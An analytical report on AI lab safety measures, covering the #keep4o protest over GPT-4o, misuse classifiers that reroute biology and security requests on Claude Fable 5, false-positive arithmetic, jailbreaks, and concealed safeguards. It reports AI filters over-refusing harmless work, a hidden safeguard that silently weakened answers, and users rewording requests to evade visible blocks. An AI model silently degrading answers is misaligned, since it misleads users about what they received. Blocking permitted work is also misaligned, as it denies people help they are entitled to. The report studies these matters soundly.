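Wu's study covers nearly the whole dispute. It collected 61,846 original posts with the hashtag, by 6,270 accounts in 38 languages, from August 2025 to March 2026. An AI model sorted the 57,419 posts that were clear enough to classify, giving each a single main theme. (The model was GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the one the protesters wanted back.)

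| Main theme | Share of classifiable posts |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's response and users' trust in it | 15.3% |
| Experiences with GPT-4o | 14.9% |
| Organizing the protest | 10.9% |
| User rights and AI governance | 9.7% |
| What made GPT-4o special | 9.5% |
| Changes to the model's configuration, including routing and safety mechanisms | 7.9% |
| How OpenAI managed the transition | 6.7% |
| Alternatives to GPT-4o | 2.3% |
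| No clear theme | 22.8% |

Trust was thus the largest identifiable theme, about twice as common as routing and other changes to the model. However, the trust category covers whether OpenAI ignored, provoked or misled its users, not whether they thought the company was good at preventing harm. Also, a post expressing distrust of OpenAI because of the router could count under trust or routing, but not both.

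Of the 27,560 posts with a specific demand, 46% called for OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, 42% called for it to keep or restore access to GPT-4o, and 21% objected to interventions in the model's behaviour, including safety restrictions. Among posts that gave reasons for keeping the model, 37% cited a trusted bond with it, while 11% cited personal support or a history of working together. Attachment was again a more common reason than practical dependence, though Wu's categories don't match Lai's exactly.

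These percentages are rough. Wu has so far checked the AI's work only for the reasons, not for the themes or demands. In that check, a human and five models agreed moderately well on a sample of 200 posts.

Early reactions to the removal differed sharply by language. *The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) compared 74 Japanese and 76 English posts from August 8 and 9 and found expressions of attachment in 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones. English speakers more often joked, insulted OpenAI or criticized how it ran the platform. Naito attributes the gap to cultural differences in how people see themselves in relation to others. Over 90% of the posts came from X, so the gap could also reflect who uses X in each language.

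Naito measured only how people wrote about their loss, in posts that date from before the router existed. Nobody asked them whether they would accept a law or a safety update, and someone who mourns a chatbot can still favour strict rules for AI. The study therefore doesn't show that attachment affects "regulatory acceptance", the term used in the paper's subtitle, or that it shortens the time in which companies and regulators can still change a model, as Naito warns in the conclusion.

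### Had the newer models lost their empathy?

Protesters often described GPT-4o's successors as cold or robotic. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested that claim with 14 scripted conversations by a clinical psychologist, on subjects such as grief, panic attacks and a teenager looking for an AI friend. The user's ten messages were the same every time. Three OpenAI models each went through every conversation five times, which produced 2,100 replies, and an AI judge scored them from 1 to 10 on six scales. These are the averages for the three scales that matter most here:

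| Scale | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognizing a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy could easily be due to chance. The newer models were better at recognizing a crisis and worse at avoiding risky advice, and both differences were statistically significant. In a conversation with a 17-year-old who had a history of self-harm, GPT-4o's average score for recognizing the crisis fell to 3.6 in the early messages, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. In a conversation with a user who had panic attacks, GPT-4o gave safer advice, scoring 9.68 against 7.64.

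If these results are right, the model that users missed for its understanding more often failed to recognize when someone was in danger. Users who weren't in danger would have had no reason to notice. The advice scores also don't fit the complaint that newer models had simply become more restrictive, since GPT-5-mini was more willing to give advice than GPT-4o.

The finding on empathy is weaker than the paper's title suggests. GPT-5-mini is a smaller model than the full GPT-5, and Keeman and Keeman tested all three models through the API, without ChatGPT's router or its memory of past chats. They also instructed every model to "be warm", which may have evened out the difference users complained about. They may not have tested the version of GPT-4o that people loved, since Wu notes that OpenAI never released a fixed copy of ChatGPT's later version for developers; the newest such copy dates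 from November 2024. A product of the first author's company judged the replies, and no human rated them.

The judge scored empathy as recognizing and validating feelings, but users who called GPT-5 cold might have meant its humour, its rhythm or the length of its answers. OpenAI changed GPT-5 and its successors in response to the complaint about warmth. Keeman and Keeman suggest that GPT-4o was less consistent, so people remembered its best moments. Yet o4-mini's empathy scores varied even more, and it didn't inspire the same devotion. The researchers attribute this to fewer people having chatted with it.

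### Was safety a pretext?

One user in Lai's collection of posts asked people not to blame GPT-5, because "OpenAI is greedy". In a fuller version of this folk theory, OpenAI talked about safety when its real aims were to save money or avoid lawsuits. The theory fits some of OpenAI's decisions better than others.

| Decision | Reason OpenAI gave | Fit with saving money | Fit with avoiding lawsuits |
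|---|---|---|---|
| Removal, August 2025 | A better model was ready | Plausible | Possible |
| Router, September 2025 | Extra care in sensitive conversations | Poor | Good |
| Age prediction, January 2026 | Protection for teenagers, freedom for adults | Poor | Good |
| Retirement, February 2026 | Little use, and a focus on newer models | Good | Possible |

Saving money best explains GPT-4o's retirement, since running an old model for few users takes staff and computing power away from newer ones. OpenAI more or less said so. Safety can't have been the pretext for the retirement, because OpenAI didn't offer it as a reason. OpenAI did justify the router by safety, but sending messages to reasoning models should cost more, because they spend longer on each answer. Some messages apparently went instead to an undocumented model called gpt-5-chat-safety, according to *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed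 Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, an account of the discovery by a user, lex-au. That model's running cost is unknown.

Fear of lawsuits is a much more believable motive. OpenAI announced the router a week after the Raine family sued. But fear of lawsuits over suicides gives a company a selfish reason to prevent them, so it doesn't make the measure a sham. Safety would be a mere pretext only if the measures did little for the people they were supposed to protect.

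The available evidence suggests that the safety measures had some effect. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that an update on October 3, made with more than 170 mental health experts, reduced unsatisfactory responses to people in distress by 65–80%. Neowin's *OpenAI says GPT-5 can recognize and respond to mental health crises* reports that the updated model gave 52% fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o about suicide and self-harm, and 42% fewer in cases of emotional reliance. However, OpenAI set the standard and graded the results itself. A protester could accept the figure on emotional reliance and still object, because OpenAI counts as progress what the protester experiences as the loss of a friend. Keeman and Keeman's results on crises are useful support from outside the company, but neither their figures nor OpenAI's measure the effect of the router itself.

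OpenAI's own behavior gave the protesters better grounds for suspicion. It said the router was for acute distress, then used it for emotional topics in general, and people had to ask ChatGPT which model was answering. Only 11 days after the October update, Altman promised to relax the rules, a move Axios thought could help sell subscriptions. OpenAI also kept offering GPT-4o to paying customers for six months after restoring it, although it knew the model's weaknesses. Commercial pressure may therefore have loosened the safety rules as much as it tightened them.

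Wu reports that in November 2025 an OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" called GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model" and hoped it would die soon. The remark was cruel to people grieving over the model and can't have helped their trust in the company. But it also counts against the theory that safety was a pretext, since it suggests that at least one person at OpenAI sincerely thought GPT-4o was unsafe.

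Much of the distrust can be explained without assuming deception. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users discuss suicide or self-harm explicitly, another 0.15% show signs of unhealthy attachment, and 0.07% show signs of psychosis or mania. A router that reacts to emotional topics in general will mostly affect people outside these groups. They lose the model they chose while the benefit goes to others, so they can't tell whether the precaution is sincere or an excuse.

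### Who the hashtag leaves out

All three studies of posts drew on people who had chosen to complain or comment in public, and Lai and Wu searched for #keep4o, which is itself a demand. Users who preferred GPT-5 or never noticed the change had no reason to post it. Counting posts also gives more weight to the most active protesters. Accounts in Wu's sample averaged almost ten posts each, and Lai's 1,482 posts came from only 381 accounts. If 15% of posts are about trust in OpenAI, we can't conclude that 15% of the protesters distrusted it, or infer what share of ChatGPT users did.

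To learn how the removal affected trust among users in general, researchers would have needed to survey a random sample before and after August 7, including people who had never chosen to use GPT-4o.

Although the group was small, its protest got GPT-4o restored within days and, by OpenAI's own account, shaped the personality of later models. Persistent protest from a few thousand accounts was enough to make it hard for OpenAI to change a popular model, regardless of what everyone else thought.

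## Misuse filters that block harmless work

Unlike the #keep4o protesters, who wanted OpenAI to give back an old model, biologists and programmers complained in the summer of 2026 about being sent to one. They were paying for Anthropic's newest model, Claude Fable 5, but a safety classifier kept passing their questions to an older model. Anthropic had deliberately set the classifier to do this, knowing that many of those questions would be harmless.

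### How a lab builds a classifier

A classifier begins with written rules about what to block and what to allow. Anthropic calls the rules for its biology classifier a constitution, the same word it uses for the much broader document on how Claude should behave. When it rewrote the biology rules in the summer of 2026, it described harmless uses in more detail and asked experts inside and outside the company for comments. Anthropic says it then produced new training data to match, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still reacted to dangerous research questions.

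The rules are hard to write because the same request can come from a defender or an attacker. People look for security holes in a program both to repair it and to break into it. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people from. Scientists developing captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, isolated toxic parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Anthropic sorts security requests into benign, ambiguous and harmful ones, and its classifiers block both the ambiguous and the harmful ones.

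The safety margin is the range of probably harmless requests that a classifier blocks along with the dangerous ones. It allows for the classifier's mistakes, since a boundary drawn exactly where the danger starts would let some dangerous requests through. It also makes jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, less dangerous. Many jailbreaks work for only one narrow kind of task, and someone who gets slightly past a classifier with a wide margin will usually reach a task that was harmless anyway. Anthropic classed all the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by the end of June as minor ones of this kind.

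Anthropic worries much more about a universal jailbreak, which would open up a whole class of harmful tasks. According to the company, outsiders spent over 1,000 hours looking for one before the launch, in a bug bounty that paid people for finding flaws, and found none. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, made some progress towards one in a brief test. The filter was therefore probably hard to beat, though Anthropic doubts that any model can be completely resistant to jailbreaks.

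### Why most flags are wrong

Attackers are rare, so even a very accurate classifier will mostly flag innocent people. Suppose that 100 of every million requests are harmful. A filter catches 99% of those, which is 99 requests, and wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,900, which is 9,999. It raises 10,098 flags in total, and the share that are right is

99 / 10,098 = 0.98%

or one in 102. For half the flags to be right, the filter would have to wrongly flag only about one harmless request in 10,000, a hundred times fewer than before.

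Widening the safety margin means blocking more harmless requests for each harmful one stopped. Suppose the filter now catches all 100 harmful requests but flags 3% of the harmless ones. It stops one more harmful request than before and blocks another 19,998 harmless ones. That would be absurd if the extra request was for a phishing email, but it might be well worth it if the request was for a missing step in making a pandemic virus.

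The trade can be put as a rule. Let *p* be the chance that a request is harmful, *H* the damage if a harmful one gets through, and *C* the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking is worth it when

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

If a needless block costs the user $5 in lost time (*C*) and a harmful answer does $50 million of damage on average (*H*), the lab should block anything with more than about a one in ten million chance of being harmful. Nobody knows the real *H* for a biological weapon, so in practice the lab has to judge how wide to make the margin. Oddly, the rule gives a lab reason to block even more if it falls back to a weaker model, because an answer from that model is less of a loss than a refusal, which lowers *C*.

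A second check can reduce false positives without letting many more attacks through. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes how Anthropic screens security requests to Claude Opus 5. A probe of the model's internal activity checks every request and passes suspicious ones to a second model trained to judge them. Suppose the probe flags 99.5% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones, and the second model blocks 99.5% of the harmful requests it receives and 5% of the harmless ones. Together they still block about 99% of harmful requests, but only about 2,500 harmless ones instead of 9,999.

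Opus 5 hands over fewer security requests than Fable 5, but the two-stage filter may not be the main reason. Anthropic also kept cybersecurity tasks out of Opus 5's training, which presumably left less to guard against.

### Five percent of sessions

Anthropic's launch figure for Fable 5 was that fewer than 5% of sessions involved a fallback. Suppose the rate was exactly 5% and that every session carried the same independent risk. The chance of at least one fallback in 100 sessions would then be

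1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 0.994

or 99.4%. It would pass one half at the fourteenth session. Almost every regular user would soon have met the filter, and many would have formed a theory about it.

But sessions aren't independent, because people keep asking about their own work. Suppose 1,000 users have 100 sessions each, and 50 of them are virologists and security researchers who trigger the filter every time. Those 50 users account for 5,000 fallbacks, which is still 5% of all sessions, and the other 950 never see one. Only 5% of users have then encountered the filter, compared with 99.4% if sessions were independent.

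Test results suggest that reality lies between these two pictures but closer to the second. Vals AI, a company that tests models, found that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of questions on biology and cybersecurity, as *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports. When Vals AI counted each block as a failure, Fable 5's overall score barely changed, from 75.14% to 74.92%. But on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, its score dropped from 93.18% to 55.56%, and its rank fell from second to 94th. The blocks therefore affected a biochemist much more than a company lawyer paying for the same model.

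### Testing a model that hands over its work

When Fable 5 fell back to Claude Opus 4.8, testers had to decide whether to score only what Fable 5 did itself or to include Opus 4.8's answers, since a customer would get those.

| Tester | What happened | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | About 8% of tasks fell back | Counted Opus's answers in Fable's score |
| Vals AI | Nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions blocked | Published scores with and without Opus's answers |
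| Agents' Last Exam | About 35% of tasks blocked or diverted | Compared the tasks Fable finished alone with the full set |
| ARC Prize Foundation | Did not run its verified tests | Objected to Anthropic keeping its private questions for 30 days |

The first three rates differ widely from each other and from Anthropic's 5%, mainly because the tests contain different amounts of science and security work. Most fallbacks at Artificial Analysis were on science questions. The choice of method also affected the ranking. In Agents' Last Exam, which sets long tasks for AI agents, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it finished alone and 17.6% of those where Opus took over. Its combined score was 22.0%, behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 24.0%.

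Even professionals could miss a switch between models. Claude Code, Anthropic's app for programmers, recorded each switch in a separate log entry instead of in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model had replied. Developers using the API got a refusal unless they had turned on the fallback. Those who hadn't would have had good reason to say that Fable 5 refuses requests, while someone using the app would have said that it gets swapped for another model.

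The scores also don't stay valid for long. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an independent test using harmless exam questions, warns that its rates are a snapshot because Anthropic can change the classifier without changing the model.

Anthropic later published a more direct measure of how much the safeguards reduce performance. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, and on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, Fable scored 55.8% and Mythos 60.9%. *Made with Fable 5.1* says that in Anthropic's tests, Opus models completed most of the tasks that Fable's filters stopped, which probably lowered Fable's results. The five-point gap is noticeable, but Fable still scored higher than every other model in the comparison.

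### Launch, suspension and return

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means training a rival model on Claude's answers. Its earlier biology filters had blocked only a narrow set of questions about weapons. The company was no longer sure this was enough, because it was worried about well-funded attackers and the new models could do real laboratory science. In one test, the new models beat specialized models at predicting how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, even though Anthropic hadn't trained them for the task. Gene therapists need this skill, but it might also help somebody design a dangerous virus.

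Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic received the government's order to cut off foreign nationals. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg Government that the Commerce Department had sent it (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic publicly said the government was the reason for the shutdown. It agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe models through a fair legal process, but denied that one narrow jailbreak justified recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

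Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) defended the safeguards by saying they were "so strong that many users have complained that they are overly broad". The company was inviting people to infer from product friction that it took safety seriously, which is very close to the second premise. The argument is poor because complaints from harmless users show that a filter blocks harmless requests, which a badly made filter would also do. The statement also mentions much better evidence, the thousands of hours that testers had spent attacking the safeguards.

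The government's position was also hard to read. In February the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk because it wouldn't provide a version of Claude without guardrails against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*. Within five months, another department had pulled the company's models because someone had got around its guardrails. These were different guardrails, but a user who only followed the headlines could understandably have lost track of who wanted what.

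Fable 5 returned on July 1 with an additional classifier aimed at the technique from the Amazon report. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* describes the new limits as a response to concerns raised by the US government. Anthropic had argued that the technique exposed only routine defensive work, so it might well not have added the classifier without that pressure. But users just saw another switch to Opus inside an Anthropic product. A programmer whose harmless debugging request was switched to Opus in July had to read the company's announcement to learn that the government was involved. During the suspension, by contrast, Anthropic named the government, which it had a strong interest in doing.

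Within days, some users reported that the model had got worse since June, with coding more restricted and basic biology questions censored. They were right about coding, but biology had been almost entirely blocked since the launch, and Anthropic mentioned no change to that filter when it announced the model's return. Fable 5 had been available for only three days before the suspension, so many people probably first encountered the June biology filter in July and blamed it on the deal with the government.

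### Fewer flags in August and after

On August 7, Anthropic announced that the rewritten biology rules had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. A user with typical questions who used to see 20 fallbacks a month could now expect about three. It said Fable 5 would help people interpret lab results, understand symptoms and study biology, and would give doctors and nurses more support. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, which by then was Opus 5.

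Anthropic later described the same improvement more narrowly, as 85% fewer blocks on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. A nursing student and someone designing proteins for a drug company could have read the same headline figure, but in August the student would have noticed a great improvement and the protein designer almost none.

In cybersecurity, programmers using Claude Code could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session after the move to Fable 5.1. Part of the drop came from a rule change that let the model search for software vulnerabilities, though not write code to exploit them. Anthropic still redirected penetration testing, in which security staff attack a system with its owner's permission. Fewer flags can mean that a classifier has become more accurate, that the lab has decided to permit more, or both. Users can't tell which, and Anthropic's 60%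 figure doesn't separate the two effects.

### What researchers and developers concluded

The angriest reactions in the first two days were to a hidden safeguard that weakened answers on AI development, not to the visible filters. Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the visible filters "a little too trigger-happy for launch" and hoped the company would tune them over time, which is roughly what happened. He was not a neutral observer, but *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) also quotes people outside the company. Ethan Mollick, who teaches at the Wharton business school, wrote that Fable 5 was considerably better than nearly every other public model he had used, and did not dwell on the restrictions.

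Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, mocked a model that would decline to help with AI for cancer research, and argued that concentrating such abilities in a few hands slows science. His complaint was mostly about the limits on AI development, but it applies to the biology filter too. *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*, an article in the drug industry publication pharmaphorum, covered both the company's promises about drug discovery and the backlash over rerouted questions in biology and chemistry. Anthropic had advertised the model's scientific ability and withheld much of it in the same announcement, so some annoyance was predictable.

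*Claude's Benchmark Problems* concludes that Anthropic's safety measures had made it impossible to measure Fable 5's abilities directly, and asks how much of those abilities customers actually receive. Though exasperated by the filters, the testers also call Fable a remarkable coding model and look forward to its return, so a complaint about filters does not always mean a loss of trust.

These are public figures and specialist writers who had read the system card, or read about it, and most working biologists presumably hadn't. A virologist who saw only repeated switches to Opus might have concluded that Anthropic was timid, careful, or bad at biology, and we can't tell which from a few posts on X.

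Customers switching to rivals would be a stronger sign of discontent than posts, but the summer's events make switching hard to interpret. Nobody could use Fable 5 for nearly three weeks, so someone who moved to ChatGPT in June may have left because of the outage rather than the filter. In July, Anthropic also changed how much Fable use a subscription included. A fair test would compare biologists with another group on the same plans, such as lawyers. Both groups lost the model in June and faced the same subscription change in July, but only the biologists ran into the filter every day, so a higher rate of departure among them would suggest that the filter was the cause. Even that test would miss unhappy customers who stayed, because a fallback keeps them inside Anthropic's product.

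### Separate access for vetted users

Labs can reduce the burden on professionals by checking the person as well as the request. If a lab has confirmed that someone works at a vaccine company, their question about growing a virus is much less suspicious. In the earlier rule, vetting lowers *p* for everything that person asks.

Anthropic does this through two schemes, the Cyber Verification Program for defensive security work and the Life Sciences Verification Program for professional biology. Each loosens only the filters that get in the way of the relevant profession's work, so the cybersecurity filters still apply to a biologist with access to Mythos 5.1. By the time of Mythos 5.2, security teams could also apply for looser filters on the cheaper Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

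The biology programme was slow to start. At the June launch, Anthropic expected some biomedical researchers to join "in the coming weeks". In August it was still promising to create a way for them to join. By the time Fable 5.1 came out, the company had enrolled the first participants and hoped to admit more scientists soon. Access to Mythos 5.1 was also limited at first to organizations in the United States, while Anthropic discussed wider access with the government. An equally qualified scientist in Nairobi or Zurich would have had to keep using Opus.

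OpenAI has the same problem. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* says that standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers" doing beneficial work. The programme offers a less restricted service to selected institutions that already have a service agreement with OpenAI, after reviewing their biosafety and security controls. That suits a large drug company, but a postdoc whose university has no such agreement can't use it. OpenAI also runs Trusted Access for Cyber, a scheme for security professionals. Because both labs reserve their models' fullest abilities for people they have vetted, a biologist who left Anthropic in frustration might well have met a similar obstacle at OpenAI.

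Government pressure wasn't unique to Anthropic either. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models went through a government-mandated preview before their wider release in July.

Google is working with Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and others on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The draft has four criteria: how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's account is right, the technique that led to the June suspension would score very low on the first criterion. An agreed scale might have spared users the suspension, or at least made the dispute between the government and Anthropic more precise.

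### Is the friction worth it?

Anthropic's best argument is that the alternative was to hold back Fable 5 until its biology filter was more precise, which it estimates would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone. Releasing it with the imprecise filter meant that biologists mostly went without the model, but novelists, accountants and most programmers got it in June. The company also reports that Fable 5 could give someone trying to build a biological weapon help that they could not find anywhere else. If that is true, giving biologists inferior answers from Opus for a few months is a small drawback.

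One argument against the filter is that the people whose questions look most dangerous include many who are trying to cure diseases. Anthropic's own results suggest how much they were missing. With Mythos 5, its protein designers sped up parts of drug design about tenfold and found strong candidates for nine of 14 targets. For Mythos 5.1, two outside organizations tested the designs, and nearly 50% worked as binders, molecules that attach to a chosen target in the body, compared with 10–15% in ordinary protein design. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* presents earlier results of this kind while acknowledging that the company's most capable model still blocked such research for its customers. A company's account of its own product deserves some suspicion, but critics of the filter can cite Anthropic's own claims about the benefits without exaggerating them.

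It is also hard to show that a filter has prevented anything. Blocked users can complain, but nobody can count the attacks that would have happened without the filter. If other companies' models can do the same task, a block at one lab may only send the attacker to one of them.

That last objection is strong against July's coding filter, since other models could already do what it was built to block. It is much weaker against the biology filter, because Anthropic says Fable 5 goes beyond what people can find elsewhere in biology, and the worst outcome is far worse. A broad biology filter at launch therefore seems defensible if the lab narrows it quickly and lets vetted scientists in. Anthropic narrowed the filter for students and patients in about two months, but took longer to let in vetted scientists, who had the most to lose.

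### Waiting for better filters

By November 2026, Anthropic was no longer willing to launch models first and narrow their filters later. On November 30, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had paused general release of new frontier models, its most capable, until it could improve its misuse classifiers. He wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The pause had already delayed some launches.

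Johnson's report conflates this pause with another decision in the same essay. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's files from theft and to improve its alignment. The six weeks apply to that training delay, while Amodei gave a condition instead of a date for the release pause.

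He didn't specify whether the classifiers were missing too many attacks or blocking too much harmless work. A lab can always catch more attacks by widening the margin, but this blocks more harmless work too. A missed request could do more damage with a more capable model, so the margin has to grow with capability, and at some point the filter would block most of the uses that make the new model worth having. Better classifiers would then be the only way to release it without accepting more risk. This is one plausible explanation for the pause. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 additional employees from building models to safety and security work (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*), so it evidently expected the work to take some effort.

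Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened that morning. Investors may have been rewarding caution, but one morning's price isn't enough to distinguish that from a reaction to rumours, which had circulated all weekend, that the company had found a way to break encryption with AI.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that responsible practices spread because people reward the companies that adopt them. His main example is job candidates who tell other employers that they chose Anthropic for a particular practice, and he thinks customers sometimes have a similar effect. Customers can only do this if they recognize the practice. A biologist who runs into a filter at least knows that it exists. The release pause doesn't block requests or switch users to another model, so users who don't follow the news can only notice that the next Claude is late.

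## Why labs hide safety measures and what happens when users find out

A lab can reduce complaints about a safety measure by making it more accurate or by making it harder to notice, and the second is often quicker. Anthropic needed two months to make its biology filter noticeably more accurate. When it launched Fable 5, one of the model's safeguards weakened certain answers without notifying the users who had asked for them. Anthropic ended the secrecy within two days.

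### Unobtrusive, softened or concealed

An unobtrusive safety measure rarely interrupts users. With a softened measure, the lab gives users less than they asked for and tells them so. A concealed measure misleads users about what they received.

A measure's place on this scale depends on what a user believes about the answer she gets and whether she is right. If the lab only monitors her chat in the background, she correctly believes she got the model's best answer. If the lab has softened the answer, she knows something is missing. If it has concealed a restriction, she wrongly believes she got the model's best answer.

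| Measure | What the user gets | What she learns at the time | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background monitoring | A full answer | Nothing | Unobtrusive |
| Fable 5's visible filters | An answer from a weaker model | The switch and the model's name | Softened |
| OpenAI's safe-completion training | A partial answer | That details are missing, if the answer mentions it | Softened, at its best |
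| ChatGPT's router, September 2025 | An answer from a different model | The model's name, if she asks | Between softened and concealed |
| Fable 5's first safeguard on AI development | A weakened answer | Nothing | Concealed |

The scale ranks measures by honesty, so it doesn't predict how much they annoy people. Fable 5's visible filters interfered with biologists' work every day, while a concealed measure annoys nobody until someone exposes it.

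Unobtrusive measures can still matter a lot to some customers. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5*, Microsoft restricted internal use of Fable 5 because Anthropic retains data for 30 days, or up to two years if it flags a policy violation. Microsoft uses all other Claude models on the condition that Anthropic stores nothing.

The difference between softening an answer and concealing part of it can depend on a single sentence. If a chatbot gives a general account of a subject and adds that it has left out the dangerous details, it has softened the answer. Without that statement, the user may think the account is everything the model had to offer. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, people rated partial answers as fairly transparent even though those answers included no such statement.

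### How safe-completion training works

OpenAI used to train its models to decide whether a request was safe, then either answer it in full or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) shows how badly this could work. Someone asked o3, an earlier OpenAI model, for the electrical settings needed to set off a small firework charge from a distance. The model answered in full when the request was phrased like an engineering exercise, but refused when it began with "tell me how to light" the charge, although both versions asked for the same information.

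With GPT-5, in August 2025, OpenAI switched to training that judges the answer instead of the request. It works in four steps:

1. The researchers attach the relevant safety policy to a request and have a reasoning model consult it. The model then chooses between a full answer, general guidance without usable details, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives.
2. Another model checks the results against the policy, and the researchers discard the unsafe ones.
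3. They train the new model on the remaining examples with the policy text removed from the request, so that it learns to recall the policy by itself.
4. The new model practises on further requests. Each answer gets a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the model learns to earn a high reward, *r* = *h* × *s*.

Because the two scores are multiplied, an answer has to be both helpful and safe to do well. With invented scores for the firework question, a complete set of instructions is very helpful but unsafe, so it earns 1 × 0 = 0. "I can't help with that" is safe but nearly useless, so it earns 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, though it could have earned full marks under the old training. A general answer that points to professional standards and offers to draft a checklist might earn 0.6 × 1 = 0.6.

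OpenAI rewrote its policy on illegal activity to match. The test used to be whether a user was seeking instructions for wrongdoing, and is now whether the answer would make the wrongdoing materially easier. The model may therefore give a broad overview of how car thieves work but not a usable guide. It still refuses anyone who announces a plan to blow up a building, even if it would give the same information to someone else.

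The helpfulness score rewards "transparent, well-reasoned refusals", and GPT-5's softened answer to the firework question begins by saying what it won't provide. But the formula has no separate term for admitting an omission. A partial answer that skips the dangerous step without saying so could also score well if the grader finds it useful, so safe-completion training doesn't guarantee that users will know what was left out.

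### Did it make GPT-5 safer?

Yuan and colleagues compared two models that they had trained in the same way except for the safety method. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5. This second comparison is closer to what customers experienced, but it isolates the effect of the safety method less well because the two models differ in many other ways.

AI graders scored answers to about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. GPT-5 gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on prompts with unclear intent and 10 points on malicious ones. In the matched pair, the new method improved safety on prompts with unclear intent, slightly reduced it on malicious requests about illegal activity, and made little difference elsewhere.

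Helpfulness on malicious prompts rose by more than a point on a four-point scale in the matched pair. Part of this gain comes from how the scale is defined. A flat refusal scores 1 and safety advice that doesn't advance the task scores 2, so a model gains a point when it replaces the refusal with such advice.

Human reviewers then compared pairs of answers to 2,000 prompts about illegal activity, without seeing OpenAI's policy. They could rate the two answers as equally helpful.

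| Model | Answers judged safe | Judged more helpful than its counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Matched pair: refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Matched pair: safe-completion | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

GPT-5's failures were also less serious. On 620 prompts about dangerous biology, graders rated 14.7% of its unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

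OpenAI tested its own method here, but the results are consistent across both kinds of grader, and the matched pair makes it likely that the training itself helped. A lab can therefore reduce friction without giving up safety. The tests don't show how users would feel about the omissions. Reviewers could often see what an answer had left out because they compared two side by side, while an ordinary user sees only one.

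A later method, *ALTSTEER* (2026), preserves the point at which a model refuses and steers the refusal towards explanations and constructive alternatives. A user might find this less satisfying than a smooth partial answer, but she would know that the model had refused.

### Four reasons to hide a safeguard

The case for making measures less visible rests on four premises:

1. Visible friction costs a lab users.
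2. A visible block shows people who want to evade it where the line is.
3. A lab can aim a hidden measure more narrowly.
4. A lab that sells safety wants to show that safety costs its customers nothing.

Labs are fairly open about the first reason. In its launch announcement, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Anthropic called a fallback "a far better experience than an outright refusal". OpenAI (2025) treated refusal as an exception in the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, which told the model to follow instructions unless they fell into specific categories that called for a refusal or a safe completion. Kireyev's chat logs suggest that refusals do make users' experience worse, but often only modestly.

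Anthropic gave the second and third reasons after it reversed course. Its developer account wrote that "visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust", and that invisible ones can be "targeted more narrowly" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*). Someone who sees a block can reword the request until the notice stops appearing, so the lab has to block a wide margin of similar requests too. Without a notice, the evader can't easily tell which wording worked, and the lab can limit the safeguard much more closely to the requests it cares about.

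Anthropic said this would let it launch quickly with "very few false positives". But users can't report a false positive they never noticed, so the lab loses complaints that would help it find the safeguard's mistakes. Anthropic had relied on user reports like these to find the bugs in Claude Code that spring.

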